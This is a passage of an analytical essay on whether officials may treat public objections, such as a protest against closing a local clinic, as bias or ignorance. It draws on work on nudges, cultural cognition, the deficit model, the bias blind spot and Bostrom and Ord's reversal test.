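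The correction treats such people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. But they were told the probabilities, and if asked for the chance of getting nothing in the first gamble, they would presumably say 1 per cent. The model can predict their choices well without identifying a mistake in their reasoning.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest description, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model allows only one home per worker has to assign a single address to someone who has two, but does not claim to have discovered where that person really lives. Similarly, the doctor may need a consistent set of preferences to make a decision, and can construct one without claiming that the patient had it all along. This is reasonable when the patient is unconscious, but harder to justify for the planning office, which can ask the residents.

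This criticism goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about what behaviour can reveal, because someone like Joe may have no single reward function to find. A computer programmed to assume he has one will still produce an answer, perhaps a probability of 0.7 that he prefers cake. That looks like ordinary uncertainty, which more data would reduce. But if all the data come from a cafeteria that displays the cake at the front, more data will keep raising the probability, even though the preference would disappear if the staff put the fruit there instead.

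A nudge leaves the final decision to the person. If an employer wrongly infers that a worker wants a pension, the worker can decline it. A computer that acts on an inferred preference may not give people that chance, though its designers can make it nudge instead, by suggesting an action and waiting for an answer.

The charge of false consciousness differs from both in the cause it identifies. Marcuse thought society had given people false needs, so he wanted to change society, while Thaler and Sunstein attribute the problem to individual limitations and redesign the form. Their remedy suits Edna, but it doesn't help someone who cannot save because her wages are too low. It could also encourage an employer to mistake her poverty for procrastination.

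Both approaches can also infer an error from a bad result. *Nudge* argues that with so many Americans overweight, it is far-fetched to suppose that they are all choosing the right diet. Sugden points out in his 2016 article that the book does not identify any mistakes in these people's reasoning. It assumes that they must be making some, because obesity is bad for them. This resembles the argument that workers must be deluded because they do not revolt. But nudging leaves people who reject the diagnosis free to eat dessert anyway, while the East German builders of 1953 could not refuse their new quotas.

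### AI advisers that steer choices

Sunstein has since applied libertarian paternalism to software. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that governments could authorise or require AI-powered "choice engines", which would help people overcome ignorance and bias without taking away their freedom to choose. A draft of the article defines a choice engine as a tool that uses some information about people and their preferences to recommend what to choose (Sunstein, 2024). For example, a buyer might reject a car that costs $800 more but would save her $8,000 in fuel. A choice engine could show her the saving and label that car the best for her.

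The main attraction of an engine is that it can treat people differently. Sunstein describes evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it, although the labels are mainly meant to help the people who struggle. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. He also acknowledges that automatic enrolment could do nothing for workers who would have joined anyway and harm others who should leave but never get round to it. An engine with more information about each person could help those who need it and leave the rest alone.

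But to do that, the engine has to separate each person's preferences from their biases, which raises the same difficulties as preference inference. The buyer may care too little about the future, or she may expect to move abroad in six months. Sunstein's engine can use her answers to questions about her habits and values, which gives it an advantage over one that relies only on her purchases. It still needs a rule for what to do if she hears about the saving and says no.

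Some of Sunstein's engines simply offer a menu. A moderately paternalistic one might ask whether she is sure and require several extra clicks before she can buy the other car. A highly paternalistic one might forbid the purchase or make it extremely difficult. Only the gentler versions make it easy to opt out. Even extra clicks can be an obstacle for someone who is tired or bad with computers, and a designer can add them one at a time.

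He also warns that engines may be biased too, and that companies may use them to exploit people. For instance, a savings engine could enrol workers in funds with high fees. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the warning and calls for legal safeguards, but argues that choice engines can serve liberal goals because they can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. He draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that people know their own situations best.

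Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical reply, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If the engine knows a woman's biases and future wishes better than she does, Mill's and Hayek's argument no longer gives her a reason to decide for herself. She may still be free to refuse its advice, but after a hundred good recommendations she has little reason to check the next one. The designers could then mistake her silence for agreement, as an employer might when few workers leave a pension plan. The designers would learn more by sometimes asking people to choose before showing them a recommendation.

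### Opting out when there is only one clinic

A right to opt out protects a pension saver because her employer can give each worker a different result. She can leave the plan while her colleagues stay in it. The planning office cannot close the clinic only for the residents who agree. A resident who refuses to use the hospital still has no clinic. Even if she drives to a doctor in another town, she has not opted out of the closure, because it is the reason she has to travel.

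The office could try something closer to a nudge by booking patients into the hospital unless they ask for the clinic. Those who care most about the clinic could keep using it, and the office would learn who they are. But attendance would fall because some patients accept whatever booking they get. Suppose the clinic costs $500,000 a year to run and receives 10,000 visits a year, which is $50 a visit. If 37 per cent of the visits move to the hospital and the running costs stay the same, the cost rises to about $79 a visit. The office might then close the clinic as too expensive, even though the fall in attendance would show only that many patients follow the default. The patients who had asked for the clinic would lose it too.

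Opting out is also a poor way to tell a planner what is wrong. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) criticises Thaler and Sunstein for giving ordinary people no way to comment on or correct the planners' prescriptions, which leaves planners without a systematic way to discover their own errors. An employer who sees that 14 per cent of workers have declined a pension does not learn whether they have debts, distrust the fund or already have another plan. Residents at a public meeting can say that the last bus leaves before the hospital's evening appointments. They cannot opt out of the closure, so an office that dismisses their objection as bias takes away their only protection.

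## Public fears as ignorance or as values

Most public decisions have no opt-out, so a government needs another way to decide how much weight a fear deserves. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their errors of fact. He says officials should try to dispel the fear of a trivial risk instead of paying to reduce the risk, and should act on a serious risk even if the public ignores it. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and three coauthors replied that many fears express values, so a government that dismisses them as mistakes also ignores part of what its citizens want.

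### Small risks and large alarms

Sunstein first criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has shown that it is real. He says that the principle, taken strictly, forbids everything, because every option carries risks. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who avoids flying, for example, may accept the risks of driving without thinking about them.

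*Behind the Precautionary Principle*, the second chapter of Sunstein (2005), gives five reasons for this. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They focus on the worst case and neglect its probability, they dislike losing what they have, and they trust nature more than technology. They also forget that removing one risk can create another. Fear also spreads through conversation, and a group that discusses a danger often ends up more alarmed than its members were at the start.

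Sunstein (2002) asks in *Probability Neglect* whether people would pay twice as much to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of a gruesome cancer as to remove a 1-in-200,000 risk. He thinks strong emotion makes people give the difference much less weight than they should. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous.

His remedy is to give more power to expert agencies that compare costs with benefits. In one of his illustrations, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $50 to each person who faces it. Suppose a town of 100,000 people demands a $30 million water filter that would remove a risk of that size for everyone. The filter would prevent one death on average, but at $50 per person its benefit would be $5 million, so an analyst would advise against it.

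Sunstein accepts that people reasonably dread some risks more than others of the same size. If the townspeople dread poisoned water three times as much as an ordinary hazard, the benefit rises to $15 million, which is still half the cost. He also wants officials to consider who gains and who loses, and thinks some questions call for public debate instead of a cost-benefit calculation.

Sunstein gives some weight to fears he considers mistaken, because fear is unpleasant and changes what people do. Airport security that never stops an attacker might save lives by persuading nervous drivers to fly again. When information fails to calm people, he thinks the government should respond if the benefits exceed the costs. This treats the fear as distress to relieve rather than a concern to answer. In a passage that Kahan quotes, Sunstein suggests that the best way to reduce fear of a small risk may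 be to change the subject, since even reassuring discussion can make people more anxious. That may work, but it fits poorly with his view that a democracy should reason with its citizens.

### Which dangers come to mind

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) blame much public conflict over risk on cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's idea of a good society. They place these ideas on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to community. An egalitarian who distrusts big business will readily believe that a factory is poisoning the river, while an individualist who admires business will readily doubt it.

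Their first complaint is that Sunstein's mechanisms operate in everyone. They could explain why the public disagrees with experts, but not why members of the public disagree with each other about guns, nuclear power and climate change, as experts also do to some extent. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan gives the example of a school shooting. Egalitarians and communitarians picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. Hierarchical individualists picture teachers who could have stopped the killer if the law had let them carry guns, and become more worried about gun control. The availability heuristic may affect both groups, but it does not explain why they find different things vivid.

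This leads to the political complaint that experts may know more about the size of a risk but have no special authority on what kind of society the law should promote. Kahan observes that some people object to nuclear power because of what leaving its waste to later generations shows about a society. An estimate of how likely those generations are to find a solution does not address that objection. Likewise, if the townspeople think that no company has a right to put its waste in their water, their objection is not an amount of money, so multiplying $50 by three does not measure it.

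Kahan is less sure that governments should follow people's values. He imagines a patient who calmly accepts the larger risks of surgery but insists on knowing whether the surgeon has HIV. Research by his group suggests that this fear is more common among people with a hierarchical outlook, and he thinks it may express contempt for gay people. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Kahan, 2005), he wonders whether the dry language of costs and benefits is useful because it keeps fights over such values out of the law. Identifying the value behind a fear therefore lets people criticize that value as well as argue that it deserves consideration.

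Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is mostly another product of limited rationality. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence their judgement of facts. Both processes can produce false beliefs, and Sunstein wrote that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore errors of fact. A man might think a vaccine is dangerous because he dislikes the sexual freedom he associates with it. His dislike is a value, but it doesn't help answer the factual question of whether the vaccine harms people.

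In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) still maintained that a democracy cannot simply dismiss such beliefs, but they conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded fear, however wrong about the facts. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Although Sunstein is right that a value does not make a belief true, Kahan and his colleagues are right that people may still object after the belief is corrected. Cost-benefit analysis can easily miss that remaining objection.

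### Testing a particular fear

Sunstein's principle depends on what people would want if they had the facts right. An official can estimate this for a given fear, preferably by experiment. Suppose 70 per cent of the residents oppose closing the clinic, and many overestimate how long the ambulance journey to the hospital takes. The office could tell a random half of them the measured time. If opposition in that half falls to 40 per cent, the error accounted for much of it. If it stays at 70, the error accounted for little, provided the residents believed the figure. The office should check that they did, because the answers of residents who rejected the figure don't show what they would want if they accepted it.

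Other evidence can help to tell the explanations apart.

| What to look for | If the fear is mainly a factual error | If the fear mainly expresses values |
|---|---|---|
| People accept accurate information | Many drop their objection | Most keep it and give other grounds |
| Comparison of people with more and less knowledge | The better informed are closer to the experts | The better informed still differ according to their values |
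| Who is afraid | People of any outlook who have heard the same alarming story | People of one outlook, who often share other fears |

The indifference to probability that Sunstein emphasises can reflect either ignorance or values, so it is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Someone who has not thought about the odds will demand the same action against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 200,000, but so will someone who believes that a company has no right to pollute the water at all.

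Kahan and four colleagues tried to test the two theories against each other in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small materials. About 80 per cent of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet almost 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If emotion is a substitute for knowledge, it should matter less as people learn more. Instead, emotion influenced opinions more among those who already knew something about nanotechnology, and more still among those given information before answering. Kahan takes this as evidence that people need some information before they can tell how a technology bears on their values. He says the study is not conclusive, and the result could also mean that people used the information to support their first reaction.

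### The deficit model

Researchers who study science and the public have had a similar argument about the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so education should make them more favourable. A 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, encouraged this hope by urging scientists to improve public understanding of science.

The sociologist Brian Wynne became the model's best-known critic through his research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, described in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In 1986 rain left radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. The government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. It set the restrictions at three weeks at first, because scientists expected the soil to lock the caesium away. Clay soils lock it away, but grass on the acid peat of the hills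 kept absorbing it, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. Scientists also fenced sheep on small plots to test a mineral treatment. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the trial.

In this case, the experts lacked knowledge that the farmers had. Wynne also argued that people judge an institution along with its claims. The farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many thought the authorities had concealed the extent of the contamination. Teaching them about radioactivity would not have restored their trust. But one case is not enough to establish how often public opposition has such good grounds.

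*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between people. The relationship varied little between countries but more between fields of science. For scale, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that knowledge accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

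A later study, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It used a 2018 survey of 144 countries and found a positive correlation between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it in all but one. The correlation appeared for both actual and self-assessed knowledge. So critics who say that knowledge makes no difference are wrong, but the link is weak and concerns attitudes to science in general, which gives an official little reason to blame ignorance for opposition to a particular project. Surveys like these also cannot show that knowledge causes favourable attitudes, since people who like science may learn more about it.

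### When knowledge divides people

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the deficit explanation, which holds that people are unconcerned about climate change because they do not understand the evidence. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and gave them questions on basic science and on handling numbers. People with higher scores were slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy, whereas the deficit explanation predicts that they would be more worried.

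The averages combined two opposite trends. As scores rose, concern rose a little among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups were furthest apart at the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is sensible for each person but bad for everyone together. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but people can lose their friends' respect by holding an opinion their group rejects, so those who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend their group's view.

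Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) checked the pattern in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, using a large American survey designed by other researchers. On climate change, human evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, political or religious differences were wider among people with more education or science knowledge. The survey showed little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge seems to divide people mainly on questions that have already become markers of group identity.

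The experimental evidence is less secure. Kahan and three colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of made-up results from a skin cream trial. The rash improved in 223 of 298 patients who used the cream and in 107 of 128 who did not. More users than non-users got better, but the improvement rate was 75 per cent for users and 84 per cent for non-users, so the cream seemed to do harm. Most participants got this wrong, though numerate people did better. When a similar table described gun bans and crime, numeracy helped people much more if the right answer suited their politics. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) presents such experiments as confirming that careful reasoners are the most polarised. However, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

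Even if Kahan's account of climate opinion is right, it counts only against Sunstein's view of what causes public fears, because a skillfully defended belief can still be false. Some fears do fit the deficit model. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that people more strongly opposed to these foods scored lower on a science test and were more confident in their knowledge. They did not find the same pattern for climate change. An official could cite this study to blame ignorance for opposition to modified food, but would need new evidence for a different dispute.

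### The water that data centres use

The same argument has arisen over opposition to artificial intelligence. *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), by the writer Andy Masley, argues that people who worry about data centres' water use misunderstand its scale. Masley estimated that all American data centres used about 0.2 per cent of the country's fresh water in 2023, mostly for purposes other than AI. He also found that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* had overstated one planned centre's water use relative to a Chilean town's by a factor of about a thousand. Hao acknowledged the error, which came from a confusion of units.

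Some of the alarm does rest on mistakes. But residents of a dry county can't learn from a national percentage what a large new user would do to their water supply. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Besides water, residents objected to higher electricity bills, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Among elected officials who publicly opposed projects, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats, so this does not look like the split that Kahan found over climate change.

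Surveys about AI in general give more detail on people's reasons. Pew Research Center questioned 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned. Pew asked those who rated the risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. That answer is partly a prediction, which could turn out wrong, but it also shows that these people value those skills and relationships.

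Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested how knowledge of AI relates to willingness to use it in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Across international data and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. The people they surveyed expected the opposite. The result makes ignorance a poor default explanation for reluctance, although being willing to use a product is different from supporting a data centre next door.

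Specialists are nevertheless much more optimistic than the public. In another Pew report from 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 56 per cent of 1,013 experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts know more, but many also earn their living from AI, so the gap may reflect their interests as well as their knowledge. About as many experts as members of the public (57 and 55 per cent) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Teaching the public more about AI is unlikely to remove that demand, since experts share it.

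## When an objection is rightly put down to bias

An official who blames a protest on ignorance can give the protesters the facts and see whether they change their minds. Blaming it on bias is riskier, because people, officials included, find bias in others much more easily than in themselves.

### Why opponents look biased

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may really be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. These students still rated themselves lower, at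 5.05 against 5.85, but the gap was smaller.

The students rated themselves about as prone as their classmates to procrastination, stage fright and underestimating how long a task will take, so they did not think themselves better in every way. People usually notice these failings, at least afterwards, as when they miss a deadline. They get no such reminder when they judge evidence for their own side too leniently. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport fitted this explanation. However, the biases that people rarely notice were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity may play a part too.

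Few people admitted to a bias after learning about it. When 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that most people do this, only 19 of the 79 said that an objective measure would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. If the 91 were typical of their university, only about 45 of them could be better than the median student, so at least 34 of the 79 were flattering themselves.

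The last experiment most resembles a public dispute. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The students in those pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how far each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. High scorers rated the influence at 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves. Low scorers saw almost no difference, at 3.60 and 3.40.

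So the high scorers put the low scorers' complaint down to bias, even though the scores meant nothing and the complaint was therefore correct. The sample is small, and the low scorers may have looked more biased because they had condemned the test more strongly than the high scorers had praised it. Still, a planning office whose plan is going ahead is in much the same position as the high scorers.

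Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that this helped to explain why they chose confrontation over cooperation. Participants who were led to see an opponent as biased responded more aggressively. Aggression then makes the aggressor look biased to the other side, which creates what Kennedy and Pronin call a "bias-perception conflict spiral". If the office tells people in a packed hall that their objections are irrational, they will probably get louder, and the office should not count that as further evidence of irrationality.

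The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that even someone who reasoned perfectly well would see their opponents as biased. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he analyses bias as typically a systematic departure from a norm, so people who disagree about the norm will also disagree about who departs from it. Suppose the office gives each extra minute of travel a weight of 1 and residents give it a weight of 2. Each will see the other err in the same direction every time and conclude that the other is biased, even if both have the same evidence and make no mistakes in reasoning.

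A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) recounts Kelly's comparison with a religious student who believes his own religion but won't say that followers of incompatible religions are mistaken. Kelly calls this stance "rationally unstable". By the same reasoning, the office can't hold its view of the closure and also regard residents' systematic disagreement as unbiased. So its impression that they are biased adds nothing to the fact that it disagrees with them, since it would have the same impression if it were the biased one.

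Kelly thinks that a person who is in fact unbiased generally has better grounds for holding firm than a biased opponent, a claim he defends again in *Bias Defended*. *Bias*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, disputes this with the example of a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. He points north correctly every time he is blindfolded, yet he has no more reason to trust himself than someone who guesses. The reviewer's point matters more for a public body, because even if the office happens to be unbiased, it owes residents evidence that they can check.

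Five tests can supply such evidence. They differ in strength, and an office that relies on only one of them can easily go wrong.

### 1. Independent evidence of the bias

The office first needs evidence of the bias that does not come from the protest. Otherwise it treats the objection as proof of the very bias that is supposed to explain it, as some critics did with false consciousness. The evidence should also concern these residents and this kind of decision.

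Experiments on status quo bias suggest how to find evidence that a preference comes from bias. In one that Bostrom and Ord describe, people imagined inheriting money and choosing among four investments. Some read that much of the money was already in one of the four. They were much more likely than the rest to choose that investment, although switching would have cost almost nothing.

The office could send residents descriptions of two unnamed health services, a small clinic nearby and a larger hospital further away. A randomly chosen half would also read that the clinic already exists. If 40 per cent choose the clinic without that information and 65 per cent with it, learning that the clinic exists raises the share who choose it by 25 percentage points.

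Some of those 25 points may reflect good sense, because an existing service has shown that it can attract doctors and patients. The office can reduce this problem by telling both groups that each kind of service has run well elsewhere for ten years. Reproducing the feeling of losing one's own doctor in a questionnaire is harder, so the effect in the real dispute could be larger or smaller.

Published experiments are a weaker substitute. The studies of Californian electricity customers and of students with mugs show that the tendency is common, but not that it is affecting people in this town. Bostrom and Ord accept that irrationality is hard to prove, and they treat the published evidence as a reason for suspicion that needs a further test.

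### 2. A better explanation than the harm or the value

People can have a bias and a good reason at the same time, so the office has to compare the bias with what residents say is wrong and look for facts that the two explanations predict differently.

Nebel opens his article with the example of Coca-Cola, which in 1985 replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers protested because they wanted the old drink kept, not because they disliked the new taste, and the company brought it back. Nebel presents the case as status quo bias, but he also suggests that some people may have seen the drink as part of their culture. The taste tests could not settle whether the protest was biased, since they measured only taste, which was not what the protesters were complaining about. Better medical outcomes at the hospital may likewise be irrelevant to what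 residents fear losing.

In the clinic case, the office could compare how often residents who would lose a lot object with how often those who would lose little do. If the protest is about travel, people without cars should object more often than people with cars. If it comes from a general attachment to existing arrangements, the two groups should object about equally often.

Suppose the travel explanation predicts that 80 per cent of people without cars and 40 per cent of people with cars will object, while the bias explanation predicts 60 per cent of both groups. The office interviews ten people from each group, and objections come from eight of those without cars and four of those with cars. This result is between five and six times as probable under the travel explanation as under the bias explanation. If the office had thought bias twice as likely as travel, it should now think travel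 nearly three times as likely as bias.

The comparison can mislead when a value is spread evenly through a town. Drivers and non-drivers may be equally convinced that a town of their size deserves a doctor, and their objections would then follow the pattern the office expected from bias. So the office has to ask people for their reasons before it decides which explanations to compare. It may find that both explanations are partly right, and it should then estimate how much of the opposition each accounts for.

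### 3. The same scrutiny for supporters and for the office

People miss their own biases, so an office that examines only its opponents will find bias only in them. It has to apply the same methods to residents who support the closure and to its own staff.

Asking the staff to look for their own biases is not enough. Kishore (2024), in *Bias*, another review of the book, explains Kelly's view that people who look inward are more likely to overlook a bias they have than to find one they don't have. In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and argues that introspection must be unreliable here, whatever human psychology is like. He has since acknowledged, in *In defense of bias* (2025), that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. Still, the students who read about a bias and then denied having it are reason enough to look for an outside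 check.

One such check is to repeat the questionnaire with planners, telling half that the merger plan came from their own office and half that it came from a neighbouring district. Another is to show them two studies of hospital closures that used the same methods and reached opposite results, and see whether they judge the methods equally good. Training offers limited protection against bias. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of lung cancer treatment in which doctors, like patients, changed their preferences between surgery and radiation depending on whether they read about survival rates or death rates.

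Supporters may also be biased. Bostrom and Ord, who favour using technology to enhance human intelligence, admit that their opponents could accuse them of a bias towards the new. Residents who back the closure might do so because they like large modern buildings or own a shop beside the hospital.

The office may not be able to remove these biases, but it can set them against each other. Kelly points out that a whole can be unbiased even when its parts are biased, and Public Discourse gives the example of a trial in which each lawyer argues for one side. The district could pay for an expert chosen by the residents and let someone with no stake in the closure judge between that expert and the office's own.

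One side may turn out to be much more biased than the other, even when both get equal scrutiny. If both are biased, the office's bias does not clear the residents of theirs. The test does stop the office from holding the residents to a standard of reasoning that its own plan would fail.

### 4. The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test asks whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think so, they should explain why the present level is best. If they don't, there is reason to suspect bias.

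The reasoning is that few of the values a quantity can take are better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. Bostrom and Ord apply this to people who expect bad consequences from a safe treatment that made everyone more intelligent. Most of these people would also oppose making everyone less intelligent, so they have to explain why the current level is better than both a higher and a lower one.

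Suppose the clinic opens for 30 hours a week. Residents who fight a cut to 20 would probably welcome an increase to 40. They oppose change in only one direction, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias, however loudly they protest. Only residents who also reject longer hours would need to explain why 30 is right. The office could apply a similar test to the division of services between the two sites. Residents who oppose moving patients to the hospital might also oppose moving some of the hospital's services to the clinic, and would then have to explain why the present division is right.

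The objectors may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a change can justify leaving things alone. They agree, for example, that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present height. Risk can also be a reason, if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. The test is less conclusive for larger changes, such as closing a clinic altogether, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best one.

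Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. In their example, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison clears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord infer that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

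The double reversal test accounts for the difficulty of adapting to higher intelligence, which people would face when the poison cleared. It does not account for the harm and expense of making the change, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the treatment is safe and affordable. When a health service is reorganised, residents may object mostly to that harm and expense.

Suppose the hospital's present standard of care is worth 10 to the district, a temporary shortage of specialists would reduce it to 4, and moving the clinic's staff there would restore it to 10. Moving staff in either direction causes disruption that subtracts 3. During the shortage, the move leaves the district with 7 instead of 4. When the specialists return, care at the hospital rises to 11, and nobody would accept another loss of 3 to go back to 10. Without a shortage, though, the move would give the district 11 − 3 = 8,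 which is worse than the 10 it already has. Residents could therefore give the answers that Bostrom and Ord expect in the double reversal test and still be right to oppose the move today.

Nebel offers a defence of the status quo that does not depend on costs. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. The new children do not make up for the ones he lost, and Job has good reason to wish that his first children had lived.

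On this view, residents who say "because it is our clinic" are giving a reason rather than showing a bias. Nebel claims only that the reason has some weight, and better care at the hospital may outweigh it. The reason also applies only to things that are valuable in themselves. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or danger to anyone. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because the British already drive there. The office and the residents can then argue about whether the clinic is valuable in itself, as a family is, or only useful, like a rule about which side to drive on.

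Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, argues more broadly that inclinations such as status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. This defence is weaker, because inclinations can outlive their usefulness. Bostrom and Ord mention the taste for sugar, which helped people when food was scarce and harms them now.

Attachment also matters because residents may grieve the closure. Bostrom and Ord say that an evaluator must count people's emotional reactions to a change among its effects, so this grief counts against the closure even if nothing justifies it. They add that an evaluator can misjudge the strength of these reactions, and cite evidence that people overestimate how long their feelings will last. The office may therefore discount a resident's forecast of lifelong misery, but it cannot ignore the misery altogether.

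### 5. The person's own verdict

Someone whose objection rests on an error by their own standards should be able to recognise the error. The office can explain the supposed mistake and see whether the objector agrees and withdraws the objection. Critical theorists wanted the same kind of confirmation from workers.

The American statistician Leonard Savage came to regard one of his own preferences as an error. He had proposed the principle that when two options share a possible result, that result should not affect the choice between them. Many people violate this principle in the puzzle that Infante and colleagues discuss, which includes a choice between a certain $500,000 and a gamble for $2.5 million. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage reported that he had at first violated it too. He then wrote the gambles out as numbered lottery tickets, saw that both of his choices depended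 on the same 11 tickets, and reversed one of them.

Other people were harder to persuade. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave participants problems of this kind and then presented an argument against the choice each had made. Many of those who had broken the principle kept their original choice after reading the case for following it. An observer who still calls that choice a mistake is therefore relying on the observer's own standard.

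In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles they wanted their choices to satisfy, and gave them a financial incentive to answer carefully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with a principle the participant had accepted, the researchers pointed this out and allowed revisions. Many participants had accepted the standard principles, and many of them changed their choices to fit.

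The two results are compatible. Slovic and Tversky argued for a principle that their subjects might never have held, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict with something they had already endorsed. An office should follow the second procedure. It could ask residents early on whether the district should put emergency care ahead of convenience. If they agree and then object to a plan that does this, the office can show them the conflict. It has to let them resolve the conflict either way, because someone who sees where a principle leads may reasonably give it up.

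Admitting a bias is stronger evidence than denying it. In the experiment by Pronin and colleagues, 24 per cent of those who had rated themselves above average admitted to the bias. Suppose, very roughly, that 24 per cent of biased objectors would admit to a bias when told of it, and that 5 per cent of unbiased ones would wrongly do so. If the office initially puts the chance that a person is biased at 50 per cent, an admission raises it to 83 per cent, while a denial lowers it only to 44 per cent. A bare denial is therefore weak evidence. A denial that comes with a reason is more useful because the office can check the reason.

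Some people will also say what an official wants to hear. Residents who depend on the district for their care may agree that they were being irrational just to end the conversation. It helps if someone from outside the office does the interviews, keeps the answers confidential and asks again a month later.

### A protest that bias explains

Suppose the hospital is eight minutes further away than the clinic by a free bus that runs every 15 minutes until midnight. The clinic's doctors will move to the hospital and keep their patients. Most of the town still signs a petition against closing the clinic.

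In the questionnaire about unnamed services, 30 per cent of one group of residents choose the small clinic, compared with 60 per cent of another group who read that it already exists. Both groups have read that each kind of service has a good record elsewhere. The difference is strong evidence of a preference for the existing arrangement in this town.

The office next looks for harms and values that might explain the petition equally well. Opposition is about the same among patients and people who have never used the clinic, and among people with and without cars. When outside interviewers ask objectors what they would lose, few mention the building's history or its place in the town, and the plan already deals with the practical worries they raise.

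An independent reviewer then gives the planners and the closure's supporters the same kind of questionnaire. Their answers hardly depend on whose plan they think it is. The reviewer also checks the office's forecast against what happened after earlier closures and finds it accurate.

Most objectors also oppose the opposite change, moving any of the hospital's services to the clinic. When the interviewers ask why the present division is best, most say only that they are used to it. The disruption would be small, since patients would keep their doctors.

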